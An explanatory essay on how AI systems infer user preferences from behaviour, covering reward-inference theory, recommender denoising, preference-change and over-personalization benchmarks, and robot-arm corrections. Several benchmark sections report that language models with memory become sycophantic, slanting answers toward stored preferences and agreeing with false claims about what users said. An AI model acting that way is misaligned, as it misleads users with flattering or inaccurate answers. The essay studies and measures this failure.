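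Armstrong and Mindermann's solution is to add simple "normative" assumptions about what should count as a preference or a mistake, which observation alone cannot supply. Working systems make many such assumptions. One is that people choose what they like more often than what they dislike, which rules out the perverse steak-hater. Another is that a returned book was a mistake. Amazon's switch for excluding gifts relies on a third, that the customer's own statement about a purchase overrides the purchase. This is still an assumption, because pressing the switch is also behaviour, which Amazon has chosen to trust.

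The theorem therefore still allows preference learning if someone supplies the assumptions. In practice, the hardest part is putting numbers on them. Few would dispute that some ticket buyers are buying presents, but a designer still has to choose between 5% and 0.1%, or find a sample of buyers to ask. An obvious approach is to learn people's errors from their behaviour across many similar tasks, but Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, whose own work is described next, report that this proved difficult without prior knowledge in an earlier attempt.

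### What a wrong assumption costs

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how accurate a model of human behaviour has to be before the inferred reward is accurate. They measure the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi) = \sum_a \pi^*(a)\,\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\tilde\pi(a)},$$

where $\pi^*(a)$ is the probability that the person takes action $a$ and $\tilde\pi(a)$ is the probability that the model assumes. The measure punishes a model most for ruling out things that people do. If 5% of non-fans buy tickets and the model assumes 0.1%, the divergence is 0.15. With the two figures swapped it is only 0.05, and if the model assumes that non-fans never buy tickets it is infinite.

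Hong and colleagues first show that, in a task with continuous actions such as steering, a very accurate model of a person can still lead to a badly wrong inferred reward. For any assumed model, any set of recorded actions and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person who differs from the model by less than that tolerance in every situation, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. The proof constructs a person who departs from the model only at the recorded actions. This is possible because a sharp peak at one precise steering angle can contain very little probability. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely in practice, since the construction is adversarial and tailored to the data.

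The second result adds a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward for something increases, an action that has become less attractive can't become more attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate got better. Under this condition the error in the reward parameters $\theta$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big],$$

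where $\theta^*$ stands for the true parameters, $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones, and $c$ for how sharply the log-probabilities curve as the parameters change. The average on the right is over situations the person really encounters. Halving the error in the human model halves the bound on the squared error, so work on better models of people pays off steadily. In small grid worlds with simulated biases, and in the video game Lunar Lander with both simulated and human players, small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

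Gift purchases can violate the condition. A moderate fan may buy the band's boxed set, while a devoted fan already owns it and buys another only as a present. As liking increases, the chance of not buying the set first falls and then rises, which the condition forbids. Hong and colleagues also found a counterexample in a simple navigation task. They assume that the data would reveal the true reward if the human model were right, which excludes both Armstrong and Mindermann's problem and the problem of small samples. A single receipt is too little data to meet that assumption, even if the model uses the correct gift rate.

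In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) study the less contrived mistake of treating systematic errors as random. Most reward inference assumes noisy rationality, the idea that people usually choose the better option and that their errors are random, as in the formula with $b$. The researchers simulated people with systematic biases. Some overestimated their control over events, others expected too much good luck, and others thought only of the near future. The researchers then inferred each simulated person's reward, using either the correct model of the bias or the assumption of noisy rationality. Assuming noisy rationality could produce worse estimates than making no inference and keeping the prior.

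The ticket buyers show how data can make a model's predictions worse. Suppose that the true gift rate is 5%, so that 40% of buyers are fans. Chan and colleagues use log loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the truth, so lower is better. Among buyers, a model with the right gift rate scores 0.67. A model that ignores receipts and gives everyone a 10% chance of being a fan scores 0.98. The model that treats gifts as almost impossible scores 2.13, because it gives every buyer a probability near 1 of being a fan when most are not.

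Chan and colleagues also found that systematic errors can make preferences easier to infer if the program models those errors correctly. In their driving example, a far-sighted driver behaves the same whether or not she likes speed, while a short-sighted driver pulls out to overtake only if she likes it. Programs that had the right type of bias but were somewhat wrong about its strength still inferred preferences better than programs that assumed noisy rationality. An assistant with a rough model of buying for someone else may likewise do better than one that treats every odd purchase as a random slip, though the simulations didn't include gifts. Some robots more cautiously give less weight to a correction that no preference they can represent would explain.

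### Learning only from certain acts

Deployed systems use filters, which are rules about which records may change the preference model and by how much. They rarely calculate the probability that a purchase was a gift.

One of the older filters belongs to the Adaptive Place Advisor, a program that helped people choose a restaurant through conversation. Thompson and colleagues (2004), in *Updating the User Model*, describe three occasions on which it learned. When the user accepted a suggested restaurant, the program raised its estimate of the user's liking for that restaurant, for the attributes the user had specified (say, cuisine) and for the chosen values (say, Thai). When the user rejected a suggestion, the program counted the rejection only against that restaurant. The user had asked for some of its characteristics, so the rejection gave no reason to think the user disliked them. When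 no restaurant met all the user's conditions and the user agreed to drop one, the program reinforced all the conditions stated so far before dropping it, on the assumption that a matching restaurant would have pleased the user.

The program did not learn from conditions as the user typed them, because the designers expected people to explore at that stage. They describe this as a compromise between learning from every remark, which risked wrong conclusions, and waiting for a suggestion each time, which might have made learning too slow. When the program did learn, it raised a weight by a small amount proportional to its current size and then rescaled all the weights. If the amount were a tenth, a weight of 0.6 would rise by 0.06 and a weight of 0.1 by 0.01, before rescaling. An unusual request would therefore have little effect the first time, even if it reflected a new taste.

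Filtering by type of act removes idle exploration, but it doesn't help when a woman books a vegetarian restaurant for a visiting friend, because she accepts the suggestion as deliberately as she would for herself.

### Discounting what the model finds surprising

Recommender systems have too many users and too little conversation for such rules, so their designers look for signs of error in the training process. *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation* reports that false interactions, such as accidental clicks, tend to have high losses early in training, because the model learns the common patterns first and the odd clicks don't fit them. One version of the method discards the interactions with the highest losses, and discards more as training goes on. Another keeps them all and multiplies each recorded interaction's loss by $p^a$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the interaction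 and $a$ is a small positive number. With $a = 0.25$, an interaction predicted at 1% keeps 32% of its weight and one predicted at 80% keeps 95%.

Discounting high-loss interactions counteracts the Bradley-Terry rule, under which the most surprising choice changes the estimate most. But a high loss only shows that the model gave the interaction a low probability. A misclick has a high loss, and so does a purchase by one of the few people who collect accordion records. If the system discounts the collector's purchases, it never learns to predict them, and their losses stay high.

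Personalized denoising, a refinement from 2025, compares an interaction's loss with the same user's other losses instead of with everybody's. This should help the collector, whose purchases all have similar losses. It offers less protection to the man who has just given up meat after ten years of steakhouse bookings, because his first vegetarian booking is the kind of outlier within a user's own history that the method is designed to detect.

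To test a denoising method, researchers need to know which interactions were false, and they rely on their own normative assumptions to decide. They may count a news click as false if the reader left within seconds, or a purchase if the buyer rated it poorly. These rules are sensible for accidental clicks and regretted purchases, but they miss well-chosen gifts, which the buyer may rate five stars.

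### Counting the evidence

A third type of filter accepts a preference only after enough separate records support it. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for personal assistants published by Meta and university researchers in August 2026, used this kind of filter to turn social-media histories into user profiles reliable enough to test assistants against. A language model, GPT-5.5, proposed up to three preferences for each like, save, long view or other informative event, and gave each preference an initial confidence score. The pipeline then looked for other events that supported the same preference. Explicit events, such as likes, counted for 1 point each, and implicit ones, such as watching a video to the end, counted for half a point.

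| Preference | Minimum initial confidence | Points required |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting, explicit evidence | 0.75 if a liking, 0.55 if a dislike | 20 |
| Lasting, implicit evidence | 0.75 if a liking, 0.55 if a dislike | 50 |
| Short-term | 0.75 if a liking, 0.55 if a dislike | 3 |

Each implicit event was worth half a point, so 50 points meant 100 implicit events. The pipeline applied a stricter rule to skips, which made up 63.8% of all events. A person may skip a post for reasons unrelated to its content, such as a bus arriving, so only many similar skips in a short time could count as a dislike.

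Under these rules, a concert receipt would rightly fall far short of counting as a lasting preference, while hundreds of golf photos would pass if each counted as a separate event. Adding up points treats events as independent, and what the total means depends on how much each event reveals. If every view raised the odds of a real interest by 5%, a hundred independent views would raise its probability from 10% to 94%. If the feed kept showing the same topic because of one early click, the hundred views would be much weaker evidence.

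Jiang and colleagues say they found the thresholds empirically for this dataset, so the values are hand-set, and nothing suggests they would suit another service. The dataset averages more than 4,000 events per user over 30 days, and about 5% of these, or roughly 200, are explicit. Twenty explicit points is therefore about a tenth of an average user's explicit reactions in a month. A person who goes to the opera twice a year would never reach that total, however much they loved it.

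Of the paper's 1,554 sustained trajectories, each following one user's interest in one category, 77% were reinforced by repeated activity, 13% diminished, 8% were emerging and 1% were short bursts (figures are rounded). Because the analysis covers sustained trajectories, single odd events had little chance of appearing in it, so the 1% figure is not the rate of anomalous observations. Thirty days is also too short to tell a passing enthusiasm from a lasting one.

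The users are also synthetic. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset pools the histories of about ten real users with overlapping interests, then draws new users from the pool. A trajectory may therefore combine one person's growing interest in baking with another's long-standing one. Pooling may also hide short bursts of activity, because one person's week of searching for crutches is a smaller share of ten people's activity than of that person's own.

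*PersonaMem-v3* tests how assistants answer questions after a short-term interest, such as planning a cruise or shipping a car, has expired. GPT-5.5 with a written summary of the user scored about 80%, and a judging model found the outdated interest in 25.7% of its answers. With Mem0, a memory system that stores short facts and retrieves those closest in meaning to the request, the same model scored 56.9% and used the outdated interest in 51.4% of answers. A fact about cruises is close in meaning to a question about holidays even after the cruise is over. So a filter that correctly lets a one-off need into memory still has to remove it later.

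### An exception or a change

Each of these filters can discard the first sign of a new taste as noise. *PersonaMem-v3* treats isolated contradictions as noise when it builds its profiles, and it warns that a memory system may dismiss an emerging preference in the same way.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that the man with the steakhouse bookings has given up meat since his last one. If he has, he books a vegetarian restaurant with probability 0.9; if he hasn't, he still does so with probability 0.05, for friends or by mistake. After one vegetarian booking, the chance that he has given up meat is 27%. After two it is 87%, and after three it is 99%. But if a vegetarian friend is staying with him at the time of the second booking, he might make that booking with probability 0.5 even if he still eats meat. The chance that he has given up meat is then only 40% after two bookings.

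A filter that required twenty bookings before changing its recommendations would keep suggesting steak for months after the evidence had become overwhelming, while one that changed them after the first booking would be wrong about three times in four. The system can make a smaller change while it is still uncertain. At 27%, it could add a vegetarian restaurant to a list of steakhouses with almost no downside, but it would be far too early to delete his old preference.

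The 2% was a guess, and there is little data on how often tastes change. Some comes from *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models notice changes in preference. The paper reports a study that followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Every two weeks, participants named a new experience they were planning and rated six of their preferences that it might affect, on a seven-point scale. Two weeks later they rated the same six again. Of 470 events that took place or were under way, 17.5% were followed by a move of at least three points in two to five of the six ratings. The share was 45.7% with a threshold of two points and 69.6% with a threshold of one.

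The rate of change thus depends heavily on what counts as a change. The participants had also picked preferences they thought the event might affect, so the figures don't apply to preferences in general. Some of the movement may be ordinary fluctuation in how people fill in a scale. Most participants were single, under 40, and working in data annotation or AI training. Even so, large shifts after a new experience seem too common for a system to dismiss as noise.

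A change in a user's behaviour is more likely to last if they mention a diagnosis or a new job, and less likely to last if they mention a visiting friend. One such remark can settle what would take weeks to learn from counting bookings, provided that the assistant draws the inference.

### Whether language models notice

*HorizonBench* tests the first half of that inference with 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users, each with about six months of generated conversation. In one example, a user prefers Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, and then prefers direct frameworks. The conversation about her promotion doesn't mention the new preference. Later she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, and the model must pick the reply that suits her now from five options, one of which suits her earlier preference. Because a program generated the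 users, Li and colleagues know when and why each preference changed, which real conversations wouldn't reveal.

The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Scores were this low partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five language models had all got wrong without seeing the history, which removed questions where a good general guess would succeed.

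The direct evidence that models keep relying on old preferences is weaker than it appears from the headline scores. The outdated option received 29.2% of the wrong answers, compared with the 25% expected if they were spread evenly over the four wrong options. On average, the models answered 25.1% of questions about changed preferences correctly and 27.9% of those about unchanged ones. All 25 models scored lower on changed preferences, by an average of 2.7 points (before rounding), but they failed nearly as often when nothing had changed. Much of the difficulty is in identifying any preference from a long history.

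Li and colleagues isolated the problem better in a further test. They asked two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 200 questions about changed preferences, using different versions of the history.

| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the conversations that bear on the preference | 27.0% | 58.0% |
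| The same, plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on those conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help, so the models weren't simply losing the evidence among thousands of messages. Stating the change improved results by 22 points for Astra and 11 for Argon, which suggests the models had failed to infer the new preference from the event. Results were worst with the notes, even though the models were told to record any preference that had changed and why.

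Searching the history for relevant passages also fails. BM25, a standard method that matches words, found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while a random selection of the same size would have found it for 22.1%. A conversation about becoming a chief executive shares few words with a question about being liked. Counting mentions would often have worked, since the new preference appeared more often than the old one in about two thirds of the histories. But the models being tested didn't follow the count. On questions from two of the three language models that generated the data, they were less accurate when the new preference was more frequent.

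Some of the questions may have no clear answer. For a sample of 60 questions, Li and colleagues showed three people the old preference and the user's side of the conversation about the event. A majority chose the intended new preference for 86.7% of the questions, and all three did for 42 (70%). On those 42, Argon scored 76.2% with the full history and Astra 33.3%. Ambiguity therefore explains some of Argon's errors but few of Astra's.

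All of this measures one kind of error, keeping a preference that the user has outgrown. *HorizonBench* doesn't add one-off events, such as a gift or a friend's dinner, to the history to test whether a model wrongly abandons a preference that still holds. A developer could raise the score on changed preferences by making an assistant update more readily, but the same adjustment might lead it to conclude from one vegetarian booking that the man had given up steak.

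## How a stored preference affects unrelated requests

Once an assistant has saved "enjoys heavy metal" to its memory, that note can worsen answers that have nothing to do with music. The note may record a false preference, for example if the assistant inferred it from concert tickets the user bought as a present for a brother. A true preference can also become a misplaced preference if the assistant uses it where it doesn't belong, such as by adding a guitar joke to a letter to the tax office.

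These faults need different remedies. An assistant that used preferences only where they were relevant would keep heavy metal out of the tax letter, but it would still recommend the wrong concerts. Deleting the false preference would fix the concert recommendations, but deletion wouldn't help the coffee lover with the Australian itinerary, whose memory file is accurate. A false preference can also be applied to unrelated requests, which spreads the original mistake beyond the domain it came from.

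Four benchmarks from 2026 measure how readily language models apply a preference stored as text to requests it should not affect. They provide much less evidence about false preferences, because they nearly always treat the stored preference as true.

### From the memory file to the answer

A typical memory system converts the request and every stored item into lists of numbers called embeddings, then fetches the items whose embeddings are most similar to the request's. It tends to return something even when no stored item is relevant. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) asked questions unrelated to anything in a user's history, and the memory systems still retrieved many entries, most of them with low similarity.

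In one example, a user named Caroline asks for budgeting strategies that anyone could adopt. The system adds text to the prompt about her hope of adopting a child, her painting and her liking for purple, along with the hobbies of Melanie, the other speaker in the recorded conversations. The added text ends with an instruction that the answer "must not violate any of the user's preferences", so a model that brings adoption into its budgeting advice is partly following its instructions.

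Requiring a closer match between the stored preference and the request wouldn't solve the problem. When a basketball player asks how a friend who pulled a muscle while jogging can recover, the player's sporting history is close in meaning to the question, but the question is about his friend. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) tested similarity as a filter. The filter classified each pair of a preference and a request by whether the preference should be ignored, used alongside general advice, or allowed to determine the answer. Similarity alone gave the right classification 36% of the time, barely better than guessing among the three options.

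A language model calculates the probability of each word it writes from all the text in its context, including text irrelevant to the request. A stored preference therefore changes these probabilities once it is in the prompt. Feng and colleagues attribute over-personalization mainly to "attraction bias", a tendency to reuse and build on words and styles already in the prompt.

In one example, a user's stored preference describes a lively home full of people and frequent small reunions. The user asks for Valentine's Day gift ideas for their cat, which has been moody. Researchers marked the words in the preference that had no bearing on the cat, such as "lively", "reunion" and "atmosphere", and compared the model's next-word probabilities with and without the preference in the prompt. Adding the preference raised the probability of these words from near zero to much higher levels, and the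 answer drifted towards party suggestions.

A small change at each step can add up over a whole answer. If "party" had a probability of 0.01% at every word of a 200-word reply, it would appear 0.02 times on average; at 1%, it would appear twice. Each appearance then becomes part of the text that the model continues, which can make related words likelier still. (The numbers here are invented. The cat is a single case with hand-picked words, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't establish how common it is.)

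Hu and colleagues examined attention weights, which determine how strongly a model draws on each part of its input. In Qwen3-8B, a word of retrieved memory received on average more than twice the attention of a word of the user's question. High attention doesn't prove that the memory caused a particular error, but it is consistent with the other findings.

### Adding memory to the same model

OP-Bench measures how much memory harms a model's answers by asking each model the same questions with and without it. The benchmark has 1,700 questions for 20 users, built from LoCoMo, a collection of long conversations. Some questions test whether the answer includes irrelevant personal details. Others test for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or balance. GPT-4o-mini judges both kinds. The remaining questions test whether a model gives nearly the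 same answer to different questions. A program measures this by comparing embeddings. All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

Hu and colleagues tested six models, each with four memory systems. The smallest reported drop in average score was 26.2%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash with simple retrieval (from 70.6 to 52.1), and the largest was 61.1%, for Qwen3-235B with a system called MemOS (from 81.2 to 31.6). Each percentage is relative to the same model's score without memory. No single formula reproduces all the averages from the published category scores. If the three categories are weighted equally throughout, the drops range from about 32% to 54%.

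By either calculation, simple retrieval of past messages did the least harm in all six models. Systems that condense conversations into facts or build a profile of the user did more harm. For GPT-4o-mini, the score on wholly unrelated questions was 99.9 without memory, 77.6 with simple retrieval and 38.0 with MemU, a more elaborate system. This may be because summaries are vaguer than the messages they replace. Caroline's memory, for example, includes a preference for "meaningful emotional connections", which a model could work into almost any answer. The pattern may not always hold, since *PersonaMem-v3* found that memory modules increased over-personalization in some models and reduced it in others.

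The drops on OP-Bench are also presumably larger than ordinary requests would produce, because of how its questions were chosen. For each candidate question, reviewers compared an answer written with memory to one written without it, and kept the question only if memory had made the answer inappropriate. They kept 1,700 of the 4,289 candidates they reviewed.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, separate the sources of personal context by giving 13 models a user profile, retrieved conversations, both or neither. The profile has ten attributes, including age, profession, health, emotional state and a stated preference. Their benchmark, PRISK, has 3,000 test cases, including factual questions whose answers don't depend on who is asking. In one example, a user who has inherited some money asks what liquidity means in finance.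 Gemini 2.5 Pro offers condolences on the death of the user's grandparent, then turns the definition into advice about the inheritance.

A language model scores the answers for irrelevant details and sycophancy. For advice questions, the researchers pool the suggestions made to many users, mark those that would be useful to a given person, and count how many of these the answer includes.

| Score, averaged over 13 models | No personal context | Profile and retrieved conversations | Drop in points |
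|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from irrelevant personal details | 100 | 54 | 45.9 |
| Share of useful options included | 81% | 40% | 41.7 |
| Resistance to sycophancy | 87 | 25 | 61.7 |

Wang and colleagues print the drops with percent signs, but they are points on a scale of 0 to 100. As percentages of the starting scores, the drops would be 46%, 51% and 71%. Only the figure for useful options can be read directly as a proportion of something in the answers. The 45.9-point drop in the first row doesn't mean that 45.9% of answers contained irrelevant details, because the judge graded each answer on a five-point scale.

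The models in this average also differed widely. With both the profile and retrieval, GPT-5.4-mini still scored 96.5 for avoiding irrelevant details, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6.

Most of the harm came from the profile. The average score for avoiding irrelevant details was 51 with the profile alone and 95 with retrieval alone. In OP-Bench, by contrast, all the harm came from retrieved memories. The difference is probably due to PRISK's router, which first decides whether a question needs any memory. Retrieval may therefore add nothing to the prompt, whereas the profile is always included.

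### Knowing when to hold back

Feng and colleagues built the RPEval benchmark to test whether a model can tell a relevant preference from an irrelevant one, which a drop in score after adding memory doesn't show. They tested four models on 953 items that people had checked. Each item pairs an everyday request with a preference, and the correct treatment is to ignore the preference, use it alongside general suggestions, or let it dominate. When the right choice was to ignore it, people did so 86% of the time and the models between 6% and 38%, even though the instructions explicitly told the models to consider whether the preference applied.

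The larger models did even worse when they had to write an answer. Under the standard prompt, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 ignored an irrelevant preference in only 2% to 7% of their answers, as judged by GPT-4.1. Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model, did so in 46%. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. The written answers support this, but in the multiple-choice test the smallest model scored lowest, at 6%. When several preferences were stored and all were irrelevant, the three larger models never ignored all of them in an answer.

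*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses situations where few people would dispute the right answer. An assistant writes to a tax official, a bank's loan officer or a court clerk on behalf of a user who likes, say, jokes, emojis and bold type. The bold type may help, but the jokes should be left out. The benchmark combines 10 invented users, each with five preferences, with 39 formal tasks, which makes 1,950 decisions. All three annotators had to agree on whether each preference was appropriate. The entire memory goes into the prompt, so the models don't have to retrieve anything. In a separate check, all ten models could list every preference.

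The main measure is the misapplication rate, the percentage of unsuitable preferences that a model applied anyway, as judged by DeepSeek-R1. It ranged from 38.5% for Mistral 7B to 86.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. A second rate is the percentage of suitable preferences that the model applied. The two rates would be equal for a model that ignored context, and some models came close. Gemini 3 Pro applied 88.7% of suitable preferences, hardly more than its 86.5% for unsuitable ones. Mistral 7B had a low misapplication rate because it applied few preferences of any kind, including only 49.8% of the suitable ones. GPT-5.2 was best at telling the two kinds apart, applying 87.3% of suitable preferences and 41.0% of unsuitable ones.

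Stored preferences can also make a model complete the requested task less fully. Gemini 3 Pro's letters averaged 4.86 on a five-point scale for task completion when the memory held no preferences, and 3.75 when it held some. GPT-5.2's letters were about equally complete either way.

Allowing a model to reason before answering raised both rates in the two model families that Yoon and colleagues compared. When reasoning, the models seemed to treat preferences as instructions and follow them more thoroughly. When the prompt also told a reasoning model to leave out unsuitable preferences, it did better than the version without reasoning.

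### What the remedies cost

Each group tried to reduce the misuse of memory without retraining the model. Hu and colleagues tested five ways of filtering or condensing the retrieved text before the model answers. The most effective for most memory systems was showing a model worked examples of discarding irrelevant memories. Feng and colleagues built RP-Reasoner, which infers what the user probably meant from how they worded the request. For each possible use of the preference, it estimates how well the wording matches what a user with that intention would have written, and how plausible that intention is for this user. It ranks the options on both and picks the one with the best combined rank. Yoon and colleagues told the model to be selective, and Wang and colleagues had it consider, before answering, whether the personal information was necessary.

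| Remedy | Model | Misuse of memory | Useful personalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering with worked examples (Hu and colleagues) | GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 | OP-Bench score rises from 46.3 to 66.4, against 83.1 without memory | Strong filters often lower recall of past conversations, by up to 8.5 points |
| RP-Reasoner (Feng and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 | Correctly ignores 70% of irrelevant preferences, up from 6% | Correct use of supporting preferences falls from 100% to 98% |
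| RP-Reasoner (Feng and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | Correctly ignores 78%, up from 46% | Correct use of supporting preferences falls from 94% to 78% |
| Instruction to be selective (Yoon and colleagues) | Gemini 3 Pro | Misapplication falls from 86.5% to 12.8% | Correct application falls from 88.7% to 84.9% |
| Instruction to be selective (Yoon and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | Misapplication falls from 41.0% to 21.5% | Correct application falls from 87.3% to 86.6% |

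The trade-off for Gemini 3 Pro looks favourable, but it applies to formal letters with uncontroversial answers. RP-Reasoner's results worsen when a memory contains both relevant and irrelevant preferences, as a real one would. When tested on such mixed memories, GPT-4.1 handled every preference correctly in only 1% of written answers, with or without RP-Reasoner. RP-Reasoner also needs roughly twice the computation of ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

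Feng and colleagues found that, on problem cases from a commercial assistant, reminding the model that some preferences might not apply reduced the share of answers that treated every preference correctly from 48% to 13%. RP-Reasoner raised that share to 73%.

Reflection works well against unnecessary mentions of personal details but much less well against subtler effects, such as a user's job affecting which suggestions the assistant makes. It raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant details from 15.6 to 91.0. But GPT-5.4-mini's share of useful options only rose from 39.1% to 45.4%, compared with 86.5% with no personal context. Wang and colleagues' before-and-after comparison doesn't test whether models still used the profile when they should have. Hu and colleagues found a similar limit. With MemU, the best filter raised GPT-4o-mini's score on unrelated questions from 38.0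 to 79.5, but its repetition score only from 54.0 to 63.2.

Choosing a simpler memory system can mean worse recall. With GPT-4o-mini, MemOS over-personalized more than simple retrieval but scored 77.9 for recalling past conversations, compared with 48.7 for simple retrieval. Over-personalization and better recall don't always go together, since Mem0 also over-personalized more than simple retrieval but scored 6.1 for recall. Some assistants instead keep a separate memory for each project, so that unrelated preferences never enter the prompt.

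### When the stored preference is false

A relevance check doesn't catch a false preference when the user's request is about the same subject. A false record that the user "enjoys heavy metal" is relevant to a request for concert tickets, so even an assistant with a perfect score on BenchPreS would use it.

In one PRISK test, Wang and colleagues took questions on which models had slanted their answers towards the user's stated preference, then reversed that preference in the profile, so that a user who had favoured A now favoured B. The answer switched to the opposite side in 94.8% of cases. The models had no way to check which preference was true, so a false one might affect answers as strongly as a true one. However, reversing a user's past choices changed few of the correct predictions made by the reward models in *Using Context Is Not Enough*. The tasks and models differ too much for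 a strict comparison, but an explicit statement of a preference may well affect a model's output more than the choices it was inferred from. If so, recording a doubtful purchase as "enjoys heavy metal" would increase the error's effect and hide the evidence that could expose it.

Memory can also make a model more willing to accept false claims about what the user has said. OP-Bench has 200 questions of the form "Do you remember when I told you I studied abroad in Germany?", about things the user never mentioned. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting these false claims fell from 68.5 without memory to between 22 and 27 with it. The other five models scored 26 to 44 even without memory. An assistant that agreed and then saved the exchange could store a false memory of the user, although OP-Bench doesn't test that step.

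The number of answers a false preference affects depends on how often the assistant applies it to unrelated requests. Suppose a user has one false sentence about music in memory and makes 100 requests a month, four of them about music. If the assistant applies the sentence to all four and to 40% of the rest, it affects about 42 answers. Reducing the 40% to 13% would lower the total to about 16, and applying the sentence only to music requests would lower it to four. These totals assume that the false sentence is already in memory. None of the four benchmarks starts with a gift, a slip or a shared account and checks what the assistant writes into its memory, so they can't be used to estimate how many users have such a sentence.

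## Limiting what one correction may change

A person who corrects a machine may want only one thing fixed, such as the height at which a robot arm carries their coffee or a joke in an e-mail drafted by an AI assistant. The system has to decide what else, if anything, should change as a result. Shrinkage and filters limit how much a single correction counts. A designer can also limit which learned preferences it can change.

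One argument for limiting what a correction may change is that a single act reveals little. The man may dislike jokes in general, or only this joke, or only joking with a client who has just lost a parent. His edit is even weaker evidence about other situations, since he may want no jokes in any client e-mail but several in a wedding speech. Another argument is that a change confined to one domain is easier to notice and undo. If the assistant stops joking with clients, he will see the result the next time he writes to one, and he will probably remember why. If his speeches have become drier too, he may not find out until the wedding, and he would have little reason to connect the speech with an old e-mail. On these arguments, a system should make the narrowest change that accounts for the correction, and widen it only when it has more evidence.

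All of these points have exceptions. If someone removes walnuts from a recipe because of an allergy, the allergy matters just as much for restaurants and birthday cakes. A change limited to a few situations may be easy to trace, but it can still go unnoticed if it is slight. Learning each domain separately also makes estimates less reliable, since each has less data. Whether limiting corrections helps is therefore partly an empirical question, and some of the most direct experiments on it use robot arms.

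### Changing one weight or all of them

A robot arm that works near people usually treats a push as a disturbance. It gives way while the person is pushing, then returns to its planned path. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) instead treats the push as evidence that the plan was wrong.

Their robot scores a path by multiplying each feature's total along the path by a weight and adding the results. The features might be how close the cup stays to the table and how upright it is. When someone pushes the arm, the robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push, keeping the start and end points fixed, and assumes that the person prefers the bent path. It then updates its weights:

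$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\big[\Phi(\xi_{\text{bent}}) - \Phi(\xi_{\text{planned}})\big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of weights, $\Phi(\xi)$ is the list of feature totals along a path $\xi$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Losey and colleagues derive the rule as an approximation to a Bayesian estimate in which the weights have a normal prior with variance $\alpha$, centred on the robot's initial guess. As with the restaurant assistant, an assumption made before the first correction determines how far that correction moves the weights.

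This is the "all-at-once" rule, because it changes the weight of every feature that differs between the two paths. Suppose the robot starts with a weight of 0 on closeness to the table and 1 on uprightness, and the step size is 0.5. The woman's push raises the closeness total by 0.6. She doesn't mean to teach the robot anything about the cup's angle, but her hand isn't quite steady, so the push also lowers the uprightness total by 0.2. The new weights are 0.3 and 0.9. After four identical pushes they are 1.2 and 0.6, so the robot gives twice as much weight to keeping the cup low as to keeping it upright.

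The "one-at-a-time" rule assumes that each push is meant to change a single feature. It picks the feature whose total changed most,

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \big|\Phi_i(\xi_{\text{bent}}) - \Phi_i(\xi_{\text{planned}})\big|,$$

and updates only that weight. The same push now gives weights of 0.3 and 1, and four pushes give 1.2 and 1. A later push can still change the other weight. (In the full version of the rule, the robot would work out how its best path would respond to a change in each weight and see which response the push most resembled. That was too slow to compute during a push, so Losey and colleagues simplified it to the largest change, with all features scaled to the same sensitivity.)

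The one-at-a-time rule depends on the intended change being the largest one. If a clumsier push raises closeness by 0.4, as intended, but accidentally lowers uprightness by 0.5, the rule cuts the weight on uprightness to 0.75 and leaves the weight on closeness at 0. The all-at-once rule also cuts the weight on uprightness to 0.75, but it raises the weight on closeness to 0.2.

### What happened when people pushed the robot

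Losey and colleagues first compared the rules in a simulation where a point moving across a plane stood in for the arm. The simulated person wanted the cup nearer the table and didn't mind how close it came to their body. The two rules behaved identically when the pushes were perfect. But when the pushes were noisy and tended to pull the cup towards the person, the person had to correct the all-at-once robot during 5.24 time steps on average, compared with 3.56 for the one-at-a-time robot. The all-at-once robot learned the wrong preference from this bias early on, and the person had to use later pushes to correct it.

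The researchers then asked twelve people to teach a real seven-joint robot arm. In one task the robot carried a cup too far above the table, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. Participants saw the desired path beforehand so that everyone taught the same thing, and they knew which rule the robot was using.

| Measure | Only table distance wrong | Table distance and cup angle wrong |
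|---|---|---|
| Match between final and correct weights | No significant difference | One-at-a-time better |
| Table distance on the path the robot had learned | One-at-a-time worse | One-at-a-time better |
| Cup angle on the path the robot had learned | One-at-a-time better | One-at-a-time better |
| Changes to weights in the wrong direction | Fewer with one-at-a-time | Fewer with one-at-a-time |
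| Time and force that people spent pushing | No significant difference | No significant difference |

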